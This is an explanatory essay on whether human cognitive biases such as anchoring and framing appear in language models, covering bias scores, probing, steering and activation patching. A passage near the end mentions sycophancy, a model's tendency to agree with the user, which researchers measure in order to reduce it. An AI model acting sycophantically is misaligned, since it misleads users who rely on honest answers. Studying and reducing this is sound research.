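# Do human cognitive biases carry over to language models? Behaviour, internal representations, and what would refute the analogy

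## Cognitive biases, and what goes on inside a language model

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated norm. The errors tend to fall in the same, predictable direction, rather than scattering in every direction as bad guesses do. Much of the field goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who argued in the 1970s that people judge probabilities and quantities using a few mental short cuts, or heuristics. These heuristics usually work well but occasionally produce large, predictable errors.

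Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often err in the same direction as people on tests of cognitive bias. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found that people and several models both tended to do better on logic problems when the logically correct answer was also believable. Similar answers do not show whether anything inside the model plays the role that a mental representation plays in a person. To find out, researchers need to combine the paired questions of experimental psychology with methods for reading and altering the numbers inside a model.

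### Measuring a bias

A single answer seldom reveals a bias. Someone who guesses that African countries make up 45% of the United Nations may not know the real share. Experimenters therefore write two versions of one question. The treatment version contains a trigger, a detail that should not affect the answer. The control version omits the trigger or replaces it with another. The norm is that both versions should get the same answer, and the bias is the difference between the answers they get.

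Anchoring, the pull of a previously seen number on a later estimate, shows the design at its barest. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw a 10 and 45% in the group that saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap. (Psychologists have several theories of why an arbitrary number should have this pull.)

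A framing effect is a change in people's preferences caused by describing the same options in different words. The best-known example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), in which 152 students chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students chose between the same two programmes, described by the number of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. This time, 22% chose the certain option. The reversal violates the norm that a preference should not reverse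 when only the description changes.

The content effect is the influence of a conclusion's believability on judgements of whether an argument is logically valid. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate it with two arguments. Given that all students read and that some people who read also write essays, people often conclude that some students write essays. Given that all students read and that some people who read are professors, far fewer people accept that some students are professors. The arguments have the same form, and both are invalid because the readers in the second premise need not include any students.

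The same designs work on a language model with little change. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built 30,000 tests covering 30 biases. In one of the anchoring tests, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must set a budget for promoting a new service, and it picks one of eleven options from 0% to 100%. The treatment version differs only in adding a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. *Instructed to Bias* (2023), a study of models tuned to follow instructions, also keeps control items as close as possible to treatment items, removing only the feature that triggers the bias.

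A bias score turns the gap into a number. Where one option is the target, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes the simplest version: the share of answers that pick the target in the treatment, minus the share that pick it in the control. For the disease problem, with the certain programme as target and the lives-saved wording as treatment, that gives 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.50. Swapping the two wordings would give −0.50, so researchers have to fix the meaning of the sign beforehand. For answers on a scale, Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, uses

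s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

where μ_T and μ_C are the average positions of the chosen option in treatment and control, n is the number of options, and k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. If the marketing manager's average choice moves from the fifth option to the eighth out of eleven, the score is 3/10, or 0.3. Malberg and colleagues divide by the larger of two deviations instead of by the length of the scale, so the same pair of answers can get a different number under their measure, although both run from −1 to 1.

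These scores don't measure which of the two answers was better. Kraishan states that the score measures susceptibility to an irrelevant feature, not the quality of either answer alone. Consistency is also a rather weak norm. Tversky and Kahneman imagined a person who consistently believes that tails becomes likelier with every head in a row, and comparing that person's answers to matched questions might not reveal the mistake. Some tests, including those of the content effect, therefore compare answers with a correct one derived from logic or the rules of probability.

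Any norm a test adopts needs to be justified. Participants saw the wheel of fortune produce its number, so they had no reason to treat it as information. The 87% in a manager's brief is less clear-cut, because a reader could take it as a hint about what such budgets normally look like without obviously being wrong.

### Other things that go by the name of bias

Clinical psychologists use the term "cognitive distortions", which goes back to Aaron Beck's 1963 work on depression, for habits of thought that contribute to depression and anxiety. Chen, Lu and Wang (2023), in *Empowering Psychotherapy with Large Language Models*, give an example of all-or-nothing thinking: "If I cannot get my Ph.D., then I am a total failure." Another distortion is catastrophising, the habit of expecting the worst. Language models appear in this literature mostly as assistants. Chen and colleagues tested whether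 models can detect distortions in what patients say. Qi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Does "Reasoning" with Large Language Models Improve Recognizing, Generating and Reframing Unhelpful Thoughts?*, also had models write such thoughts on request and reword them more helpfully. A model can do these tasks well or badly without having any cognitive distortions itself.

Social stereotyping is a different kind of bias. A typical test describes an ambiguous scene involving people from different groups and asks a question that the description does not answer. The correct reply is "Cannot be determined", and a stereotyped guess counts as biased. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts such items in one of its four families of cognitive bias and anchoring in another, so its overall figures cover both. Most of the evidence on whether human biases carry over to models concerns the kind of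 bias that the paired tests above measure.

### From text to hidden states

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens may be words or parts of words; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A model converts each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises step by step. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, an "activation vector" or the "residual stream" (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026).

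Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, but never backwards. The second works on each token separately. Both add their results to the token's hidden state instead of overwriting it, so a change made at one layer carries through to later layers.

The forward-only rule helps bias researchers locate a trigger's effect inside the model. The control and treatment prompts are identical until the added question about the 87% begins, so their hidden states are identical up to that point too. Any effect of the trigger must occur at that point or later.

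After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. So a biased answer to the budget question is a shift of probability from some option tokens to others. When a model first writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, the tokens that follow depend on that reasoning too.

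Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern all these steps. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token across a very large body of text. Later tuning adjusts them again for a narrower purpose. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes how developers may train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, or on people's preferences between responses. A prompt changes only the hidden states, not the weights, and only while the model is working on that text.

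### Reading hidden states, and changing them

A hidden state with thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector, and the usual way to find one that corresponds to some property is to subtract averages. Huang and colleagues collect hidden states h from N prompts that favour a bias and N matched controls, and compute the difference of means:

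v = (1/N) Σ h_i(bias) − (1/N) Σ h_i(control)

Suppose a model's hidden state, recorded just before it answers the budget question, has only two numbers. Three control prompts give (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3). Three prompts containing the 87% give (5, 1), (6, 3) and (7, 2). The averages are (2, 2) and (6, 2), and subtracting the first from the second gives v = (4, 0). On average, the trigger moves the state four units along the first axis and not at all along the second.

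A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from hidden states. Here the single rule "first number above 4" sorts all six prompts correctly. In practice, researchers train the probe on some hidden states and test it on the rest.

Steering means adding a direction to the hidden states, or subtracting it from them, while the model runs. Suppose the remaining layers of the toy model multiply the first number by ten to get the budget percentage. The control prompts then produce 10%, 20% and 30%, the treatment prompts produce 50%, 60% and 70%, and the bias score is 0.4. Subtracting v from (6, 3) gives (2, 3), which lowers the answer from 60% to 20%.

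Suppose instead that the remaining layers use only the second number. The hidden states are the same as before, so the probe is just as accurate. But the remaining layers don't use the information about the trigger that the probe detects, so both sets of answers average 20%, the bias score is zero, and subtracting v doesn't change the answers.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden states. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) states that probing finds correlations and cannot establish causes. It may not even find the intended correlation. Huang and colleagues report that one of their probes, with over 99% accuracy, had only picked up whether a prompt contained an extra instruction. By contrast, an intervention that changes the answer shows that the model can use what the intervention altered.

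A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. Braun studied steering on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality, and found that it worked much more reliably for some behaviours than for others. His explanation is that a single direction approximates some properties poorly. So if steering has no effect, the model may not be using the information, or the direction may not capture it well.

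Activation patching is an intervention that needs no direction. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) define the version they discuss as overwriting some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing how the output changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes a sentence about the city of the Colosseum with "Rome". The researcher runs a matching sentence about the Eiffel Tower, saves the hidden state at the token "Tower" in layer 20, and puts it in the corresponding place in the Colosseum run. The model then answers "Paris". But when Lincroft and colleagues translated that hidden state directly into vocabulary, the top-ranked token was "France" and "Paris" was third, which suggests that such readings shouldn't be taken too literally.

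Researchers can find out which hidden states carry an effect by repeating the swap across layers and tokens. Paired bias questions suit this method well because the rest of the text lines up for the swap when two prompts differ only in the anchor, such as 10 in one and 65 in the other.

### Triggered, instructed and representational bias

A prompted distortion is a systematic shift in a model's answers caused by its prompt. The term is unrelated to Beck's cognitive distortions. A prompted distortion is called a triggered bias when its cause is a detail that should not matter. For example, the 87% in the marketing manager's brief moves the model's answers towards that number without any instruction to do so.

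An instructed bias is one that the prompt explicitly calls for, or nearly so, by telling the model to trust a heuristic, adopt a persona or take on a mood. Huang and colleagues placed short passages headed "Reasoning Guidance" before their test questions. One passage stated that similar past cases are often a reliable guide to the future and that such heuristics usually give reasonable answers. An opposing passage warned that past cases are not a reliable guide and that the heuristics can lead to systematic errors. A model that relies on past cases after the first passage is largely following instructions, so the result is weaker evidence of a human-like bias than it would be if an irrelevant number had produced the same behaviour.

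Representational bias is a persistent structure in a model's hidden states that links properties the task requires it to keep separate, and it does not depend on any such addition to the prompt. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) computed the difference between a model's mean hidden states for arguments it judged valid and for those it judged invalid. They did the same for statements it judged true and false, then measured the cosine between the two resulting directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average was between 0.53 and 0.64 in two models from the Qwen family. It was only 0.10 to 0.13 between validity and an unrelated property, whether one term names a broader category than another.

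In the two-dimensional picture, suppose validity points along (4, 0) and plausibility along (3, 4), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. Moving a hidden state five units towards "plausible" then also moves it three units towards "valid", whatever the argument's logical form.

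## The case that human biases carry over, and the objections to it

Researchers who look for human biases in language models usually expect to find them because people are prone to cognitive biases and models learn from text that people wrote. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) write in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* that models therefore "can also be influenced by these biases". The full argument needs four premises.

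1. Human text carries the marks of human judgement, including its systematic errors.
2. Pretraining adjusts a model's weights until the model predicts that text well.
3. Predicting the text well favours encoding what produced it, and human judgement is a large part of what produced it.
4. What a model encodes in this way does the same work when the model answers a question as a mental representation does when a person answers it.

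Premises 1 to 3 support the behavioural analogy, the claim that models' answers shift under the same conditions and in the same direction as people's. A weak version of premise 3 is enough. If large estimates tend to follow large numbers in human writing, a model that learns only this correlation will set a bigger marketing budget after reading "87%", even if it encodes nothing about how people arrive at estimates. Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues make only the weaker, behavioural claim in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, where they describe bias "functionally resembling cognitive bias".

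The representational analogy, which concerns the internal structure behind the shift, also needs premise 4. A psychologist who knows about anchoring can predict that people who saw the number 65 will guess high, without guessing high herself. Similarly, a model might encode anchoring as a fact about the people whose text it predicts, but not use that fact when a user asks it for an estimate.

According to Millière and Buckner (2026) in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, philosophers commonly call an internal state a representation only if it carries information about some feature and the system uses that information to produce its behaviour. A representation must also be capable of being wrong. In their example, a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe classifies the subject as plural, and shifting the hidden state towards "singular" corrects the verb, then the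 model probably misrepresented the subject.

For anchoring, this leaves at least two ways to go wrong. A model could encode too high an estimate of the right budget, or it could encode a sensible estimate that the 87% later overrides. Premise 4 requires the model to go wrong in the same way people do, but psychologists disagree about which way that is.

### "Just" next-token prediction

Some critics reject premise 3. They say that developers train a model to predict the next token, so that is all the model does, and it has no judgement to be biased. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call this kind of dismissal "Justaism", because it relies on the word "just" and often fails to name the capacity that models are supposed to lack. But a simple objective can produce a complicated system. The paper's deliberately absurd example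 is evolution, which also has a simple objective, so by the same reasoning people are "just next-child producers".

Millière and Buckner call the critics' mistake the redescription fallacy, which is treating the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that a reductionist who says models just predict tokens could equally say they just crunch numbers.

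Hussain and colleagues also give a positive reason to accept premise 3. The people who wrote the training text had aims, and a model that captures those aims can predict the text better. For example, working out what a negotiator wants makes it easier to guess the next line of their email. Hussain and colleagues cite research in which predicting human text brought models into closer alignment with human brains.

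This makes premise 3 plausible but gives little support to premise 4. Hussain and colleagues argue only against ruling out cognition of any kind, and set aside whether models' cognition is human-like. They also grant that evolution may have had a richer environment than a body of online text. Training favours anything that improves prediction, including shallow patterns. Millière and Buckner note that superficial changes to a task's wording can make a model's performance collapse, which sceptics take as a sign that the model relied on familiar examples rather than the task's structure.

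Premise 2 is also incomplete because it leaves out the later tuning that most current models go through, although pretraining still uses most of the data and computing power. A bias in a finished model could therefore have come from either stage, and some biases may owe little to human text. Sumita and colleagues give the example of order bias, in which rearranging the options in a multiple-choice question changes a model's performance. This could simply reflect how a network handles position.

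### From like answers to like processes

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, ask what follows if a model's answers match people's. They wrote about neuroscience, where researchers compare artificial networks with brain scans and human behaviour, but their objection applies just as well to bias.

Guest and Martin argue that researchers often reason as if a model that matches the human data must do what people do. The defensible claim is only that if a model does what people do, it should match the data. To infer from a match that the model does what people do is to affirm the consequent, like concluding from a wet street that it has rained, when a water main may have burst.

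They add that researchers don't treat P → Q consistently, counting matches as evidence for the analogy but hardly counting mismatches against it. If P → Q were true, a model that plainly did not do what people do could not match the human data. Yet when image classifiers mistake an obvious panda for a gibbon because of imperceptible changes to the pixels, as they can, researchers tend to respond that the network needs different training or a different design. They seldom conclude that networks are the wrong kind of model.

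The inference fails because of multiple realisability, the principle that very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Guest and Martin give the example of two mantelpiece clocks that look alike and both tell the right time, although one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Someone who reasoned by analogy from the clockwork one would wrongly conclude that the digital one needs winding.

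Anchoring could also have several mechanisms, so three models could each have a bias score of 0.3 for different reasons. One might start from the 87% and adjust downwards. Another might give extra probability to any number that appeared recently. A third might have learned from business writing that managers who mention large shares tend to set large budgets.

Even in people, the answers didn't reveal the mechanism. Tversky and Kahneman supposed that their subjects started from the number on the wheel and adjusted too little. The philosopher David Thorstad writes in *Cognitive bias in large language models* that studies tracing people's reasoning over the next two decades found no sign of this process in that experiment or other early ones. Better evidence for it came later, from questions where people supply their own starting point. For example, people asked when George Washington was first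 elected president may start from 1776 and work forwards.

The natural reply is that nobody needs a deductive proof. A wet street does make rain more likely, and a match across many varied conditions makes a shared mechanism more likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let S be the hypothesis that model and human share a mechanism, R a rival hypothesis, and M an observed match. Then

P(S | M) / P(R | M) = [P(S) / P(R)] × [P(M | S) / P(M | R)]

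Suppose S starts with a probability of 10% and R with 90%, and a test produces a match with probability 0.9 under S and 0.6 under R. One match multiplies the odds on S by 1.5, which raises its probability only to about 14%. Ten independent matches multiply the odds by about 58 and raise the probability to about 86%. A mismatch has probability 0.1 under S and 0.4 under R, so it divides the odds on S by four, which cancels more than three matches.

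Matches count as separate evidence only if they are independent, and ten rewordings of the disease problem are closer to one test than to ten. The result also depends on which rival hypothesis S is compared with. Guest and Martin argue that probabilistic inference doesn't automatically escape their objection, and that inference to the best explanation works only when there are good explanations to choose from. For language models, premises 1 and 2 suggest the rival that the model has learned, by whatever means, what people tend to write in such situations. This rival predicts a match wherever human text records the human pattern. If each match has a probability of 0.9 under it, as under S, the odds don't change, and a thousand matches leave the probability of S at 10%. Varying the conditions helps only where the hypotheses make different predictions, for instance on questions unlike anything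 in the training text.

Researchers can at least choose such conditions. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, observe that artificial networks, unlike psychological theories, generate testable predictions for arbitrary inputs. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, recommend looking at characteristic errors and biases instead of mainly at success, since many different processes can produce the same behaviour. By that standard, it is sensible to study biases when looking for shared mechanisms. However, some known differences count against S. *Representation Without Control* (2026) cites findings that models react to wording in ways that people do not, and that their answers vary less across personas than real people's answers do.

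People also disagree about where S should start. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics of using language models to study human language, defends the expectation that models and people will converge on similar mechanisms. One critic, Resnik, imagines boxes belonging to aliens and asks why anyone would expect the boxes' workings to correspond to human cognition. The reply accepts this as a good thought experiment for the present situation and grants that mapping such different systems onto each other still needs work. Someone who shares Resnik's doubts will start S well below 10% and need far more evidence.

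### When the shared thing is an error

Mismatches between human and model behaviour can mislead too. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) distinguish performance (how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for a task) from competence (its capacity to meet that standard under fair conditions). Researchers readily suspect that a model has succeeded without competence, but Millière and Rathkopf think researchers too rarely ask whether a model has failed despite having it. They call this neglect auxiliary oversight.

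They describe three things that can hide a competence:

- **Extra task demands.** Models often do worse when researchers ask them which of two sentences is better English than when researchers simply compare the probabilities the models assign to the sentences. In another case, people outperformed models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. Given a few examples in the prompt, models did as well or better.
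- **Too little computation.** Millière and Rathkopf tested a model that refines its hidden states over a variable number of steps. One sentence described someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few steps the model favoured "jars" as the missing word, and after more steps it favoured "glow sticks".
- **Interference.** A network can learn a general method for modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and still give wrong answers because sums it memorised earlier get in the way.

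They also criticise mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. A network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no human adds that way. But a model that looks up memorised sums in a giant table is not competent, because it can't handle new ones, as Millière and Rathkopf (2024) say in an earlier version of the paper.

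These arguments concern competence, and they apply differently to a bias, because a bias is an error. The rules of arithmetic determine what counts as being able to add, whatever the method, but no such rule determines whether two errors are the same, because that depends on how each one was made. If two pupils both write that 7 × 8 = 54, for example, one may have misremembered the table while the other lost count adding up eights.

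So the case against chauvinism can't defend the representational analogy against evidence that humans and models use different mechanisms, because that analogy claims that a bias plays the same role inside both. It can defend the more modest claim that a model is biased if its estimates follow an irrelevant number, whether or not they do so for the same reasons as human estimates.

Someone studying competence wants to set auxiliary factors aside as interference, but someone studying bias may want to study the interference itself. For example, a model might be able to work out whether an argument is valid but still lean towards believable conclusions in its answers. Under Millière and Rathkopf's framework, the model could still count as logically competent, and the lean would be treated as interference. A bias researcher would want to know whether people's reasoning goes wrong through the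 same kind of competition between validity and believability.

Too little computation, on the other hand, could produce an error that only looks human. A model that has to answer at once might fall back on the 87% because it cannot first work out a budget, in which case a chain of thought might remove the effect. Lack of effort seems a poor explanation of the human error, since paying people for accuracy did not reduce it in the wheel experiment.

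Millière and Rathkopf propose alternating between behavioural experiments, which find failures, and mechanistic studies of the network's internals, which help researchers decide between explanations of those failures. The results then inform how researchers describe the capacity they set out to study. This approach seems right for bias too, and it may split familiar categories. "Anchoring" in models could turn out to be several unrelated effects, at most one of which resembles human anchoring. They warn that studying internals carries its own risk of anthropomorphic projection, because a feature that researchers can decode may have little effect on what the network does.

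### Whether the biases are errors at all

Thorstad makes a different objection. He belongs to a tradition that defends people against charges of irrationality, and he argues that the same defences work at least as well for language models. He holds that a bias must violate a genuine norm. Because models may not be subject to norms, he counts a model's behaviour as biased if the same behaviour would be biased in a person. He then examines three alleged biases.

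In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. The correct answer is the ace and the seven, because only an ace without a two breaks the rule. Fewer than 10% of people choose this pair, and many choose the ace and the two instead. In 2022, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found that a language model called Chinchilla also had a marked tendency to choose the two.

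The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater defended the popular choice in 1994. They supposed that people want to find out whether aces and twos go together in general, and expect both to be rare. Imagine 100 cards, ten of them with an ace. If the rule holds, all ten have a two on the back, and suppose that nine of the other 90 cards do as well. Ten of the 19 twos, or 53%, then have an ace behind them. If aces and twos are unrelated, the figure is only 10%. On these assumptions, the two is a more informative card to turn than the seven, because the chance of finding an ace behind a seven is zero if the rule holds and 10% if it doesn't. Thorstad concludes that anyone who accepts this defence of people should accept it for models too. The defence is less convincing where the instructions make clear that the rule covers only the four cards on the table.

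Thorstad's next case is availability bias, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs into five classes. One class, "negative", means no interaction and makes up 85.2% of the dataset. Lin and Ng then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and reasoned that an unbiased model should pick each class 20% of the time. After training on all 25,296 examples, the model picked "negative" at a rate 52 percentage points above that.

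Thorstad replies that a model with no other information should go by what it has learned about how common each class is. The uniform standard is also arbitrary, since merging the four other classes into one would raise the "unbiased" rate for "negative" from 20% to 50%. The model chose "negative" 72% of the time against a base rate of 85.2%, which supports his suggestion that it relied too little on its training. But with a smaller training set of 100 examples, it chose "negative" almost 98% of the time, 77.7 points above the uniform rate. That looks like overreliance, unless the small sample happened to contain hardly any other classes.

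This case has little bearing on the analogy. Availability bias in humans depends on what a person can recall and how easily, but Lin and Ng measured the influence of everything in a training set, which involves no recall.

The last case is anchoring in code. Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt gave programming problems to two code-writing models, Codex and CodeGen. Before each problem they placed a function that began with up to eight lines of the correct solution and then went wrong, for example by printing a value instead of returning it. With this code added, the models solved fewer problems and often copied the faulty lines. Thorstad objects that the added code was relevant, since it closely resembled a correct solution, and that it is reasonable for models trained mostly on helpful prompts to treat a prompt as helpful. Homebuyers similarly offer more for a house with a higher listing price,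 and that price carries information about the house's value. To establish a bias, Jones and Steinhardt would have to show that the models gave the code too much weight.

He is right about the burden of proof, but the experiment offers some evidence of overuse. Each prompt also contained a description of what the program should do and examples of correct outputs, so a model that copied a faulty line was following the weaker of two sources. The defence also doesn't apply to the wheel of fortune, because its number was plainly arbitrary.

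If the human response and the model's response are both reasonable, the behavioural analogy still holds, because it only concerns when answers shift and in which direction, but the shared behaviour is no longer a bias. The representational analogy loses support, because two systems can agree on an answer because it is a good one, even if they reach it differently. For example, two calculators with different circuits both give 56 for 7 × 8.

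Thorstad also argues in the opposite direction, building on an observation by Dasgupta and colleagues. It would be more surprising for radically different agents to make the same mistake than to find the same solution, so a "bias" that appears in both people and models may not be a mistake. This argument would be strong if people and models had arrived at their answers independently, but models learned from human text and may have picked up human mistakes along with correct answers.

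Thorstad accepts that at least one alleged bias is real and undesirable, the framing effect in language models' answers to the disease problem. He says so in a shorter piece, also titled *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), which discusses Alaina Talboy and Elizabeth Fuller's finding that models' outputs show the human pattern on that problem. Good reasoning can't explain why people and models agree in a case like this. The remaining explanations are that models imitate human text, that people and models share a mechanism, or that unrelated causes happen to produce the same bias.

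## What would refute the analogy

Comparing a model's answers with people's tests the behavioural analogy, and examining its internal representations tests the representational one. The analogy can hold or fail on each test, so there are four possible outcomes for each bias in each model.

| | Answers shift as people's do | Answers do not shift as people's do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal structure matches the prediction | Both analogies hold | The behavioural analogy fails; the representational analogy survives if a later step corrects the shift |
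| Internal structure does not match | Only the behavioural analogy holds | Both analogies fail |

If both analogies hold, the question about 87% raises the marketing manager's budget, and the hidden states that cause the rise play the same role as a mental estimate does in people. If only the behavioural analogy holds, the budget rises just as much, but for some other reason. If both fail, neither the answers nor the hidden states follow the human pattern, although the result might differ for another bias in the same model.

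The top right cell needs more care because a model could form a biased intermediate estimate and correct it before answering. An estate agent, for example, might be swayed by an asking price, notice it and correct her valuation. Her answers would look unbiased, even though the process that misleads other people had affected her too. Similarly, a model's middle layers could form a budget estimate skewed towards 87%, which later layers or a chain of thought then corrected. Overcorrection could even push the answers in the opposite direction from people's. The representational analogy would then still hold for the intermediate estimate. If the model never formed a skewed estimate, the representational analogy fails along with the behavioural one.

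Without further conditions, researchers could explain away any unbiased answer by calling the bias "present but corrected". The estimate itself has to shift. Detecting the 87% with a probe is not evidence of a bias, because a model has to encode that number to read the question. Researchers should also be able to find the correction and switch it off, for example by overwriting the hidden states that carry it, and the human-like bias should then appear in the answers. Similarly, Millière and Rathkopf credit a model with a competence it fails to show partly because researchers can separate the competent mechanism from the process that interferes with it.

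### Five predictions

If the representational analogy holds for a bias such as anchoring, five things should follow. The "internal measure" below is how far a trigger moves the hidden state along the direction for that bias.

1. Within one model, triggered and instructed bias share a direction, and they go on sharing it in new wordings. The prediction is false if the two directions overlap no more than directions from comparable prompts that have nothing to do with bias, or if the overlap disappears when researchers reword the prompts.
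2. Removing that direction reduces triggered bias more than removing random directions of equal size does, and it spares accuracy. The prediction is false if random directions work as well, or if the bias shrinks only because the model gets worse at the task.
3. Whatever strengthens or weakens the bias in people, such as uncertainty or expertise, changes the internal measure in the same way. The prediction is false if the measure stays flat or moves the other way.
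4. The effect holds on questions that people wrote after the model's training ended. The prediction is false if the effect appears only on older questions.
5. Biases that come apart in people come apart inside the model. The prediction is false if a single direction controls two biases that vary independently in people.

Someone could accept the representational analogy and still reject prediction 1 by arguing that a person who obeys an instruction to trust a number isn't anchored by it. That objection is fair, but it would also rule out experiments that induce a bias by instruction as evidence about triggered bias.

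Only predictions 3 and 5 compare the model with people. A model could pass predictions 1, 2 and 4 with a single, stable anchoring mechanism that works nothing like the human one.

Prediction 3 can also help test the rival explanation that a model has merely learned what people tend to write. Suppose people anchor more when they are unsure of the answer. Researchers could pick questions that most people find hard but the model answers confidently and correctly without an anchor, such as the date of an obscure treaty. If the model has learned to reproduce human answers, the anchor should have a large effect on these questions. If it shares the human mechanism, the effect should be small, because the model is sure of the answer. Both predictions should reverse for questions that are easy for people and hard for the model.

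The disease problem and its usual answers have been in print for decades, so Prediction 4 guards against memorisation. A model that learned the general pattern from text would also apply it to new questions, so passing this test adds little support for the analogy, and failing it would be more informative.

For example, if a warning reduced framing effects in people but left anchoring as strong as before, prediction 5 would be that removing the model's framing direction leaves its anchoring intact. If removing a single direction for general suggestibility abolished both effects instead, the model would be organised differently from people, even if each bias looked human by itself.

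### Is a cosine of 0.2 a lot?

Prediction 1 looks easy to test. In a model whose hidden states contain 4,096 numbers, researchers can compute the triggered direction by subtracting the mean hidden state for briefs without the 87% question from the mean for briefs with it. They can compute the instructed direction the same way, using briefs with and without an instruction to treat any figure the model sees as a good guide. Suppose the cosine between the two directions is 0.2.

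Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine of zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.2 is almost 13 standard deviations above chance. But two directions share a fraction of their variance equal to the squared cosine, which here is only 4%.

Even the 4% that the two directions share may be unrelated to bias. Both treatments add a sentence to the brief, and an extra sentence changes the hidden states whatever its content. Suppose this change accounts for 20% of the squared length of each direction, and the remaining parts are perpendicular to each other. Each direction then has a component of √0.2 along a common "extra sentence" axis. The cosine between them is √0.2 × √0.2 = 0.2, so prompt format would explain the entire overlap.

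Better control prompts can separate the two readings. As *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out, a constant offset on both sides of a difference of means cancels out. So researchers should give both sides the same format:

- For the triggered direction, one brief asks whether the manager will allocate more than 87%, and the other asks whether the manager will allocate more than 12%.
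- For the instructed direction, both briefs contain the 87% question and an instruction of similar length. One instruction recommends relying on such figures and the other advises against it. Huang and colleagues adopted a contrast of this kind after their first probe merely detected an extra instruction.

The cosine should now fall to about zero if format caused the overlap, but stay above zero if the bias did. In the second case it may rise, because differences in format no longer lower it.

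The high anchor and the instruction to rely on it both raise the budget, so the triggered and instructed directions might have only the larger answer in common. A third set of prompts can check this by giving the model a good reason to raise the budget, such as describing the new service as the company's top priority instead of a minor one. If the triggered direction overlaps with the direction from these prompts as much as with the instructed one, the common part probably encodes the larger answer and not the bias.

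Random vectors are also too weak a baseline, because real hidden states don't spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) used 20 neutral factual sentences to measure how closely raw hidden states cluster, and found a cosine of 0.988 in Google's Gemma-3, which means nearly all the vectors pointed the same way. Subtracting averages removes the offset that all the states share, but the remaining differences can still lie mostly in a few dimensions.

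In the model Qwen3-14B, *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a direction for reducing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, with three families of 320 other directions.

| Comparison directions | Standard deviation of the cosine | A cosine of 0.2, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Random, in the whole space | 0.014 | 14 |
| Random, within the eight main dimensions of the hidden states | 0.34 | 0.6 |
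| Recomputed from the same prompt pairs after swapping labels at random | 0.58 | 0.3 |

The figure for eight dimensions is close to 1/√8, or 0.35, as expected if the real direction lies mostly within those dimensions. The label swaps give an even wider spread for a different reason. If every pair of prompts differs along roughly the same line, swapping the labels on some pairs reverses their differences, but the average difference still lies near that line.

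These figures compare a direction with variants of itself, so they aren't thresholds for comparing triggered with instructed bias. To test that comparison, researchers could randomly swap labels in the triggered set only, recompute its direction many times, and count how often its cosine with the unchanged instructed direction reaches 0.2. They should report the full spread of cosines, as Luo and colleagues recommend for their own comparison, because even a real overlap is hard to detect when the spread is very wide.

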